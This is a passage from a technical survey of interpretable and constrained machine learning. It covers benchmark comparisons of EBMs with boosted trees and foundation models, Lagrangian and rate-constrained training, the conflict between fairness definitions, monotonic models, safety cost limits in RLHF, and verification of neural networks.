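In the main comparison, with 37 variables, the EBM reached an AUC of 0.8430. The highest score was 0.8440, from the foundation model TabICL. The EBM was non-inferior to all nine other models with every set of variables. In the main comparison, it was also equivalent to eight of them and scored 0.0042 higher than the ninth, the foundation model TabPFN v2. The 90% confidence interval for that difference, 0.0031 to 0.0053, extends beyond the equivalence margin. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to having given TabPFN v2 the training data only in samples of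 10,000 people.

Even logistic regression scored 0.8405, so a more flexible model could add little on this survey. The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of model. The full set of 39 had included a chest scan and a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, both of which can be consequences of a heart attack. Removing these two variables lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

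*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) covers a wider range of problems, using 40 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. EBMs had the highest average AUC at 0.9188, just ahead of LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, at 0.9174. But 16 of the datasets were artificial, and most of these were built to contain particular interactions between variables. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM led by 0.9094 to 0.9080. Krishnamoorthy did not test whether the difference between the two methods was statistically significant.

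These EBMs were fairly large. On the real datasets they averaged 2,278 table cells, each holding one number from a curve or heat map, while LightGBM's models averaged 3,051 leaves. Three more compact readable methods used only 133 to 140 rules or terms, about 6% as many parts as an EBM, although a rule takes longer to read than a cell. Their average AUCs were between 0.898 and 0.900. Moving from an EBM to a compact model therefore lowered average AUC by 0.008 to 0.010, several times the drop from LightGBM to an EBM.

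The choice of readable model affects accuracy more when the target is a number than when it is a yes-or-no answer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found a clear order among readable models on 137 datasets with numerical targets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, were the most accurate, while linear models were among the worst. On 79 datasets with yes-or-no targets, EBMs had a slight lead and a simple method called naive Bayes did poorly, but the rest were hard to tell apart.

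The same comparison only partly supports Rudin's point about CART. GOSDT, the algorithm for optimal trees, took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary greedy program. Its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate. Babbar and colleagues had found higher accuracy instead, so the benefit seems to depend on the datasets and settings.

### Evidence of a gap

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to Breiman. They tested 16 kinds of model on 51 real datasets, which they selected by hand from 1,053 used in earlier benchmarks. They left out artificial data, tables made from images, and training sets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 rows. They also excluded 68 otherwise suitable datasets that need to be split by date or by group instead of at random, so the results don't cover cases such as a lender training a model on old loans and using it on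 new ones.

The ranking uses Elo, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, so the table below also gives the error gap, which is how much lower the best model's error was than the listed model's on each dataset, averaged over all datasets. "Tuned" means the researchers tried 200 alternative settings, and "ensembled" means they combined the predictions of several versions of the model.

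| Model | Version | Elo | Error gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | tuned and ensembled | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | tuned and ensembled | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | tuned and ensembled | 1292 | 14.4% |
| EBM | tuned | 1236 | 15.0% |
| LightGBM | default | 1206 | 13.3% |
| EBM | default | 1202 | 16.0% |
| Linear model | tuned and ensembled | 919 | 30.6% |

The leader is 277 Elo points ahead of the best version of the EBM, so it should win on about 83% of datasets. With default settings, EBMs and LightGBM had almost the same Elo, although the EBM's error gap was somewhat larger. Tuning and ensembling added 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM. An ensemble of EBMs is also harder to read than a single one because it has several sets of curves. The linear model did far worse than either the EBM or LightGBM, so Breiman was right if "simple" means linear.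 The benchmark includes no scorecards, rule lists or sparse trees.

### Where the gap appears

The results vary widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. The next table compares the tuned and ensembled EBM with the best result from any single kind of model in Erickson and colleagues' tests. For AUC, higher is better, and the error is 1 − AUC. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is roughly the typical size of a mistake, so lower is better.

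| Prediction task | Measure | EBM | Best model | Error removed by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' payment trouble | AUC | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1% |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.788 | 2% |
| Drivers' acceptance of coupons | AUC | 0.807 | 0.852 | 23% |
| Diamond prices | RMSE | 612 | 510 | 17% |
| Protein structure | RMSE | 4.226 | 2.912 | 31% |
| Noise made by an aerofoil | RMSE | 1.935 | 1.074 | 44% |

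On the two credit datasets, the difference in accuracy is too small to matter much. Out of 1,000 pairs of a borrower who got into trouble and one who did not, the best model would rank only two to four more correctly than the EBM. Rahman and Tabassum's frozen and retrained loan models differed by 0.053, more than ten times as much, so a lender with an outdated model would gain more accuracy by retraining it than by switching to a less readable one. An EBM would be a poor choice for predicting the noise of a wing section, because its typical error is 80% larger than the best model's.

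Erickson and colleagues don't sort their datasets by noise, but these results largely fit Rudin's two conditions. Whether borrowers repay depends on illnesses and layoffs that no loan file records. The sound of an aerofoil in a wind tunnel depends almost entirely on five measured quantities, so the data contain little statistical noise. Those quantities also act jointly, which a sum of curves and two-variable terms may approximate badly. Predicting a quantity isn't a problem in itself, since the EBM had the lowest error of any single kind of model on health insurance expenses, though by a tiny margin.

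Noise alone does not ensure that a readable model will predict as well as the best model. In the coupon survey, a driver's answer must depend partly on mood and chance, yet the EBM was clearly worse than the best model. A plausible reason is that the answer depends on combinations of three or more circumstances, in which case the second condition would fail.

Krishnamoorthy's artificial datasets show the effect of the second condition more directly. One follows a rule from modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around as on a clock. A readable model that could use only sums, differences and products of pairs of variables scored an AUC of 0.710 on it. A variant that instead combined ranges of values scored 0.997. A restriction on form can even improve accuracy if it suits the data. On another dataset, with two important pairs hidden among 100 variables, the first model scored 0.960, while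 XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, scored 0.881.

Predicting which kind of model will suit a classification dataset is still an unsolved problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes an attempt to predict the differences between readable classifiers from properties such as a dataset's size, class balance and overlap between classes. The predictions were rarely better than guessing the average difference. In practice, a developer has to train both a readable and an opaque model and compare them.

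Opaque models are still improving. TabPFN v2 led on the 33 TabArena datasets that were small enough for it and produced the best aerofoil result. Neither TabArena's 2025 table nor the heart study includes newer foundation models such as TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo-Tabular, so the current accuracy gap may be larger than these figures suggest. If Rudin's argument is right, the newer models should improve much more on physical measurements than on credit data, where most of the remaining error is probably due to chance.

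### Equally good models can make different decisions

A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for the people the models assess, because two equally accurate models can give the same person different results. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose two loan models each misjudge 20 out of 100 applicants. One is wrong about applicants 1 to 20, and the other about applicants 11 to 30. They are equally accurate but disagree about 20 applicants (1 to 10 and 21 to 30). When the prediction is yes or no, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is 40% of applicants when both error rates are 20%, and 4% when both are 2%. Noise raises error rates, so the same noise that makes an accurate readable model more likely also allows more conflicting decisions.

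The heart study gives a hint of this. The EBM's predictions correlated at 0.986 to 0.991 with those of the tree-based models, but at only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, even though TabICL's AUC was almost the same as the EBM's. The lower correlation may partly reflect a difference in scale, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare heart attack cases when they trained the EBM but not when they ran the foundation models.

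Readable models have this problem too. A rejected applicant can see from a points card which conditions led to the rejection, but not that another card, just as short and accurate, would have led to approval. Rudin reports that programs can now list all the good sparse decision trees for a dataset. A lender could then count how many of those trees would reject a particular applicant. The choice of tree hardly matters for that person if 95 out of 100 would, but it largely determines the decision if only 55 would. The lender could also use the list to pick a tree that meets a further requirement, such as similar error rates for men and women.

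## How is a model trained to meet a stated requirement?

A decision tree meets a depth limit because the training program never builds a deeper tree. Requirements about behaviour are harder to build in. A lender may want a model that wrongly flags at most 10% of the people who would repay, and nobody can tell whether a model meets that requirement by reading its parameters. Training can include such a requirement as a penalty or as a constraint.

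### Why a fixed penalty can miss the answer

If x is the model's parameters, f is the loss and g is the property to be limited, training with a constraint means minimising f(x) while keeping g(x) ≤ ε, and training with a penalty means minimising f(x) + c · g(x) for a fixed weight c. If f and g are both convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, there is normally a weight for which the solution to the constrained problem also solves the penalised one. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and Ramirez and colleagues use a small example to show that without convexity there may be no such weight.

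The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, with x between 0 and π/2. Over this range the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best x is the largest that meets the limit. That is π/6, where the sine is 0.5 and the cosine is about 0.87.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x. This sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and between them it lies above the straight line joining those two values, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where the sine is well within the limit but the cosine is as large as possible. At c = 1 both endpoints are minima, so no weight gives π/6.

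The failure comes from the shape of the trade-off curve. Plotting the sine against the cosine for every x gives a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. For a given c, all points with the same penalised sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching the curve. Because the curve bulges outwards, the last point the line touches is one of the ends. If the curve sagged towards the origin, the line would last touch it somewhere in the middle, and changing c would reach every point. A developer can't easily check the shape in advance, because drawing the curve near the required level means solving the constrained problem.

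### A weight that adjusts during training

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which changes during training. It works with the function

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ · (g(x) − ε)

and alternates between two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + a · (g(x) − ε))

x ← x − b · (gradient of f + λg at x)

The step sizes a and b are small positive numbers, and λ usually starts at zero. While the model exceeds the limit, λ grows and the second update gives more weight to reducing g. Once the model is below the limit, λ shrinks and the weight shifts back to the loss. Setting a to zero gives the fixed penalty again. If λ never stops growing, that is often a sign that no model can meet the requirement.

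These two rules are not enough for the cosine example. The correct multiplier λ is about 0.58, but even with that value, π/6 is a local maximum of the function being minimized. Each downhill step moves x further from π/6, so x swings around it or gets stuck at an end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues therefore damp the updates with a PI (proportional-integral) controller, a standard engineering tool, which computes λ from the sum of all past violations plus a multiple of the current one. As soon as x drifts above π/6, λ rises and pushes x back, and λ drops as soon as x drifts below. With enough damping, x reached the correct value at every level they tested.

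Even if a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connection weights active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of them active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs narrowed the range until a weight of 0.221 left 50.5% active, within the chosen tolerance of one percentage point. At about eight minutes each, the seven runs would take nearly an hour. A run with a multiplier took only 1.6% longer than a single penalised run, and it can reach the target at the first attempt. All seven penalised networks still classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, so a badly chosen weight did not visibly reduce accuracy in this case.

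In another test, a model had to separate 400 points into two classes of equal size while keeping the average predicted probability of class 0 at 70% or more. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. The 14 smallest penalty weights left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes brought the average to 70%, and the model classified 84% of the points correctly, compared with 74% for the penalised model whose average was closest to 70%. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values of 1 and 2.15, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer search there might have found a penalty weight that worked.

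They still recommend penalties for preferences, where no particular level separates acceptable from unacceptable models. For firm requirements, a further advantage of a stated level is that it means the same thing whatever else the developer asks for. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that must find 80% of the positive cases in India. That requirement stays the same if the developer adds a hundred others for other places, whereas a hundred penalty weights would all affect one another.

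### Requirements on rates

Many requirements limit how often a model makes a certain decision. Cotter and colleagues call these rate constraints. One example is a limit on churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one. Another is equal false positive rates across groups. For loans, the false positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the model flags as too risky.

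Rates cause a problem in training because they are based on counts. Suppose a model flags everyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. A tiny change in a parameter might move one applicant from 24.1% to 24.2% and another from 35.0% to 34.9%, which changes neither decision. The rate stays the same until someone crosses 30%, and then it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to choose which way to update x.

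Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid the gradient by turning the problem into a sequence of ordinary training tasks with different costs for different mistakes. For equal false positive rates in two groups, their method adds the following amount to the cost of flagging a repayer in group a:

λₐ / pₐ − (λ₁ + λ₂) / p

Here, pₐ is the share of all training cases that are repayers in group a, and p is the share that are repayers in either group. Suppose 80% of borrowers repay, half of them men and half women, and the current model flags too many of these men. With a multiplier of 0.08 for men and 0 for women, the extra cost is 0.08/0.4 − 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 for men and −0.1 for women. Wrongly flagging a man then counts as 1.1 errors and wrongly flagging a woman as 0.9. The program trains a new classifier with these costs, measures the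 rates again, adjusts the multipliers and repeats.

The result is a random mixture of the classifiers trained along the way, and the program draws one of them for each decision. Mixing compensates for a trade-off curve that isn't convex. In the cosine example, tossing a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5, which is better than the 0.87 at π/6. But the limit then holds only on average, since half of the tosses give a sine of 1. For loans, two people with identical files can receive different decisions by chance. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a search for a single classifier, which did about as well on test data but becomes impractical with more than a few groups.

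They tested the method on four datasets about income, rearrest, bar exams and occupations. They required each group to have either equal error rates or equal shares of positive predictions. The ​second requirement is a stronger version of a legal test of disparity in American employment rules. Almost every method they compared greatly reduced the differences between groups with little loss of accuracy, and theirs generally matched or beat the others. The Dutch census data on occupations were an exception, with the largest relative increase in errors.

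Cotter and colleagues found a remedy that works with gradients. In the Lagrangian method, the update for x needs the gradient of the constraint, but the update for λ needs only its value, which can be found by counting. They therefore use a smooth approximation of the rate to update the model and the true rate to update the multiplier. Researchers describe this as a game between two players with different goals.

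Using the smooth version for both updates would enforce the wrong requirement. If a model gives each of ten applicants a 70% probability of belonging to class 0, the average probability is 70%, but the model assigns all ten to class 0. The requirement in Ramirez and colleagues' test had the same problem, because it limited the average probability rather than the share of decisions.

In theory, Cotter and colleagues' method also produces a random mixture of models, but they prove that the mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. With two constraints, it needs at most three models. They also tried keeping a single model, which is more practical but has no guarantee.

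Cotter and colleagues recommend limiting how far a group's false positive rate can exceed the overall rate by a fixed number of percentage points, and warn against setting the limit as a ratio, such as 125% of the overall rate. Under that ratio, an overall rate of 8% would limit each group to 10%. Training could loosen that limit by raising the overall rate, since an overall rate of 16% would allow a group 20%.

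### When requirements conflict

None of these methods helps if no model can meet all the requirements at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this happens with two common ideas of fairness for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One is equal precision, meaning that the same share of people flagged as high-risk go on to reoffend in each group. The other is equal error rates, meaning that each group has the same false positive rate and the same miss rate, which is the share of reoffenders that the score fails to flag. If p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, then

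false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

This identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for every model. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the precision is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
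| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged | 583 | 350 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 233 | 140 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A developer could require a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, with the same miss rate as before. Precision would then be 78% in the first group and 60% in the second. With equal error rates, precision can be the same in both groups only if their base rates are equal or the score produces no false positives.

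Chouldechova's result explains a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County and confirmed both claims. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The identity implies that, at these rates, a score with equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because the score also missed fewer black reoffenders.

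The choice between the two requirements affects how people are treated. If courts sentenced everyone flagged as high-risk to three years and everyone else to one, then with the false positive rates in the table, people who would not reoffend would serve about six months longer on average in the first group than in the second. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so we can't decide which requirement to drop from the identity alone. We can't decide it by training a model either, and Agarwal and colleagues note that their guarantees become vacuous if the definitions of fairness contradict each other.

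### Constraints on a variable's average effect

A requirement can also describe how predictions should respond to one input variable. A standard summary of that response is partial dependence. To compute it for the debt ratio in a loan model, an analyst sets every borrower's debt ratio to 10%, leaves the other variables alone and averages the predictions, then does the same for 20%, 30% and so on. For a model h and N cases, the value at v is

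PD(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ h(v, other variables of case i).

Analysts normally plot a model's partial dependence curve after training. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use it during training to steer the model toward a curve whose shape experts already know. They state this requirement as a constraint but enforce it with a penalty. The loss is a weighted sum of the prediction error and the squared distance between the model's curve and the known shape, and they use validation data to choose a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If experts know only the general shape, the program also estimates its height and steepness.

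One test used 1,030 samples of concrete, whose strength grows roughly with the logarithm of its age. Networks trained on 25 or 50 samples made smaller errors with the penalty than without it, but with 100 samples the difference disappeared. Claes and colleagues then trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older samples. Networks trained without the penalty did badly, and applying it only at ages found in the training data helped little or increased the error. Applying it at evenly spaced ages across the whole range brought the error close to its usual level. The team got a similar result when predicting the acidity of lakes and rivers from alkalinity.

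The improvement comes from the experts' knowledge, so it depends on the assumed shape being about right. Partial dependence is also an average, so the correct average shape doesn't ensure that the model treats any particular borrower sensibly. If a loan model's estimated risk rose with debt for half of all borrowers and fell by the same amount for the other half, the curve would be flat.

### Safety limits for language models

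Developers of chatbots often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If one score covers both helpfulness and safety, a very helpful response can make up for being harmful. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues presented in 2024, separates the two. A reward model r scores how helpful response y is to prompt x, a cost model c scores how harmful it is, and training solves

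maximise the average of r(x, y) subject to the average of c(x, y) ≤ d,

where d is the developer's limit. A multiplier on the cost adjusts during training, as in the Lagrangian method.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows why a single multiplier can be enough. A language model assigns probabilities to responses, so it is already a random mixture. If training could choose those probabilities freely, the trade-off curve would have no inward dents, and the only remaining problem would be to find the right value of λ. The paper applies this idea when the model is in use, favouring responses with a high reward and a low cost without retraining the network. Training cannot choose the probabilities freely, because it can change them only through the network's weights.

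Oscillation is a problem here too. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers release the last version of a model that training produces, and that this version may exceed the limit even if the versions meet it on average. The paper proposes "optimistic" updates, which anticipate the next gradient from recent ones, and proves that they make the last version converge under certain assumptions.

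*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the developer set the limit, but it keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum. A maximum helps keep training stable. If it is too low, however, the multiplier behaves like an ordinary penalty once it reaches the maximum, and training may produce a model that violates the limit but earns more reward.

All these methods limit an average score. Suppose a harmless response scores −1, a seriously harmful one scores 20, and the limit is 0. The model could then give a seriously harmful response once in every 21 and still comply. The cost model that assigns these scores is also trained and makes errors, so a low average score doesn't prove that the responses do little harm.

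### Why a requirement met in training can fail on new data

The main unsolved problem is that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it in use. This can happen by chance. In a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who repaid their loans, with false positive rates of around 10%, the measured difference between the two groups' rates is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points. Training often stops at the limit because going further would reduce accuracy, so even a small error can put the true difference above the limit. Training also searches many models for one that complies on this sample, which makes it more likely that the chosen model complies only by chance.

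Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, prove that more data solves this part of the problem. If a class of models is learnable without constraints, it is also learnable with them, and the number of cases needed grows in the same way:

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here C is a constant, d measures how flexible the class is, δ is the accepted chance of failure and ε is now the tolerance. With at least this many cases, there is a probability of 1 − δ that the model that does best on the training data while meeting the constraints there will be within ε of the best possible loss and exceed each limit on an average by at most ε. Halving the tolerance takes four times as much data. Each population that a constraint mentions needs this many cases, so a limit on errors about women who repay requires data on that many women who repay. Agarwal and colleagues'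 bound also depends on group size. For typical classes of models, its error term is ten times as large for a group with 100 cases as for a group with 10,000.

The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply if a recession changes who defaults. It also assumes that training finds the best model that meets the constraints, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. For neural networks, Chamon and Ribeiro prove a weaker result about the Lagrangian method, in which the model still approximately meets its constraints but may lose some accuracy that more data can't recover. This drop is larger when the requirements are strict and when the network is a poor approximation of the ideal function. The proof needs convex losses, so it doesn't cover losses that are counts. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) addresses non-convex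 losses, using a similar definition of success that also allows a fixed drop in accuracy.

In practice, Chamon and Ribeiro update the multipliers after each pass through the data instead of training the network fully each time, and their guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut. The shortcut worked well in their test on census data. When the researchers reversed the recorded gender of each person in the test set, an ordinary network changed its income prediction for about 8% of people. A network trained with a limit on such changes did so for less than 1%.

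A requirement that must hold for every input is harder to learn from a sample, because a few rare cases can determine the answer. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a number θ should be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value of x, where x varies between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, but a program that sees only a sample of N cases will choose the smallest x in it. If all values are equally common, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If values near 0 are extremely rare, it can shrink as slowly as 1/log N, so halving the error from 1,000 cases would take a million cases.

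This is consistent with Chamon and Ribeiro's definition, which allows a model to break such a rule in a small share of cases. Boero and colleagues restore a faster rate by capping the multipliers. They prove that a cap amounts to letting the model break the rule for a fixed penalty. Models trained this way tend to break the rule in only a few cases.

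## Can a requirement be guaranteed for every input?

A model trained with a Lagrange multiplier may still break a rule for a few inputs. A developer who can't accept exceptions can build the rule into the model's form, so that training can only produce models that comply, but this can reduce accuracy. The developer can instead train an ordinary model and then try to prove that it complies. This doesn't change the model, but the attempt can fail, either because the model breaks the rule or because the computation takes too long.

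### Boosted trees that cannot break a rule about debt

Suppose a lender requires that the estimated risk never falls when only the debt ratio rises. Each tree in the loan model adds a number to the log-odds of default. Koklev explains that XGBoost and LightGBM enforce such a rule mainly by restricting splits and bounding leaf values.

Suppose the program evaluates a split at a debt ratio of 40%, and the best-fitting values are −0.2 for borrowers below 40% and +0.3 for those above. The program accepts the split because the riskier side has the higher value. It would reject the split if the values were swapped.

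Rejecting splits isn't enough, because the program may later divide the low-debt side by income and give low earners there a value of +0.5. A low earner whose debt ratio rose past 40% would then drop from +0.5 to +0.3. To prevent this, the program can use the midpoint of the original two values, 0.05, as a ceiling for every leaf on the low-debt side and a floor for every leaf on the high-debt side. Then neither the individual trees nor their sum can lower the risk as debt rises. This holds for each borrower separately, whereas a constraint on partial dependence only controls an average.

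### Lattices and networks with non-negative weights

A lattice model stores learned values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. With two inputs x and y, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest grid has four corners, with values θ₀₀, θ₁₀, θ₀₁ and θ₁₁. The first subscript is the value of x and the second is the value of y. The slope of the prediction in the x direction is

(1 − y)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + y(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

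This is a weighted average of two differences, so it can't be negative if θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁. These two inequalities between stored numbers therefore guarantee monotonicity in x at every point of the square, and the training program only has to maintain them. However, the grid grows quickly with the number of variables. It has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners for ten variables and more than a billion for 30. Deep lattice networks avoid such large grids by combining many small lattices.

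For an ordinary neural network, the simplest method is to allow only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. When an input rises, every neuron it feeds rises or stays the same, and so does the output. *MonoCon* (Gokhale, 2025) makes the weights non-negative by squaring them. If a higher value of a variable should lower the risk, as with the FICO score, the developer can feed in the variable's negative.

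This method can exclude useful functions. With the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, non-negative weights can produce only curves that keep their slope or get steeper. Such a network can't represent a risk that rises with debt and then levels off, so researchers keep proposing other designs. The guarantee also covers only the part of the network with restricted weights. Gokhale attached a small monotone network to a large image network, so the small network's output never falls as one of the large network's outputs rises. The guarantee does not extend to the pixels.

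### Rules about the output alone

Some rules concern only the output. Suppose a network predicts a 12% chance of default within one year and a 10% chance within two years. That is impossible, since anyone who defaults within one year has also defaulted within two. A projection layer, added at the end of the network, replaces the raw output y with the nearest point in the allowed set:

z = the point in the allowed set that minimises ‖z − y‖².

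Here the nearest consistent pair is 11% and 11%. The calculation is fast if the set is simple, such as one defined by a few linear inequalities, and training can take the projection into account. Monotonicity needs a different method because it is a relation between the outputs for two inputs, and a projection layer adjusts the output for only one input at a time.

Constrained decoding applies a similar idea to language models. Before the software picks each token, it sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the others. If the model finishes its answer, the format is guaranteed to be correct, but the content may still be wrong. Suppose a lender's system accepts only "approve" or "reject", and the model gives 6% to "approve", 4% to "reject" and 90% to words that would begin a request for more information. Constrained decoding changes the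 first two probabilities to 60% and 40%. The lender then receives a correctly formatted decision, even though the model would usually have asked for more information without the constraint.

### The price of monotonicity

Koklev measured how much accuracy monotone trees lose on five public credit datasets with three programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The design was paired. For each dataset and program, Koklev trained one model with the constraints and one without, using the same training and test cases, the same variables and the same list of settings to try. The measure was the relative loss in AUC, which scores how well a model ranks defaulters above repayers:

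price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

A price of 2.9% would lower an AUC of 0.900 to 0.874. The table gives the range of prices across the three programs, and a negative price means that the constraints raised the AUC. For the last column, which covers only XGBoost, Koklev deliberately reversed the direction of every constraint, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the estimated risk.

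| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained variables | Price | Price with reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | about 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | 2.5% |

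On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced performance. Reversing their signs caused large losses, which shows that the constraints did affect the model. A constraint that matches the real pattern removes only functions that the data would have ruled out anyway, and it can stop the model from fitting chance dips in a small sample.

The Polish data were the exception, and AUC understates the problem there. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got about 13% worse with all three programs. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for so few companies. Some of the constraints may also have had the wrong sign for these companies, since reversing all 41 signs made the loss in performance only 1.6 times as large. Five datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

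### A cancer model that contradicted its doctors

A model can have a good test score and still behave in a way that experts reject. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer. They trained boosted trees on 23 variables to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Even with 68,345 training cases, average predicted survival sometimes rose with higher tumour stages or higher levels of PSA, a protein doctors use as a marker. These reversals also occurred at values shared by many patients, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain them.

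The team asked five clinicians how each variable should affect survival if the others stay fixed. They used the majority's answers and a discussion with a clinical colleague to choose nine variables that should only lower survival, including age, other illnesses and several measures of stage. A model with these constraints had an AUC of 0.77, the same as the model without them.

Vallon and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients and made no visible difference with more. The two models' predictions for individual patients still differed at every size. When the team reversed the nine constraints, accuracy fell at every size.

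The clinicians did not clearly prefer the constrained model. Six of them looked at 216 patients in total. For each patient, they saw one bar chart per model, showing the five variables that mattered most to its prediction, and chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more, which Vallon and colleagues take as early evidence that clinicians can detect the difference. The task may have been a poor test of monotonicity, because a chart for one patient doesn't show what the model would predict if that patient's cancer were more advanced.

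### Proving a property after training

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network that has already been trained. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form:

for every input x in a set X, the output Φ(x) is not in S.

For a loan score, X could be all applications with a debt ratio above 60% and a FICO score below 550, and S all predicted risks below 10%. Testing a million such applications would not prove the statement, because X contains many more. A verifier instead calculates limits on the network's output across all of X.

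A network with two ReLU units shows how this works. It computes the distance between two numbers:

|x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the network's maximum output is 1, reached when one input is 0 and the other is 1. The simplest verifier passes intervals through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum is between 0 and 2. This upper bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent even though they can never both be positive.

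Splitting the square into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

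(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the bounds are formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead of plain numbers. The strongest verifiers use linear bounds of this kind and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

### Why the number of cases explodes

Each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units. Each network in a well-known set for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has only 300 units, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

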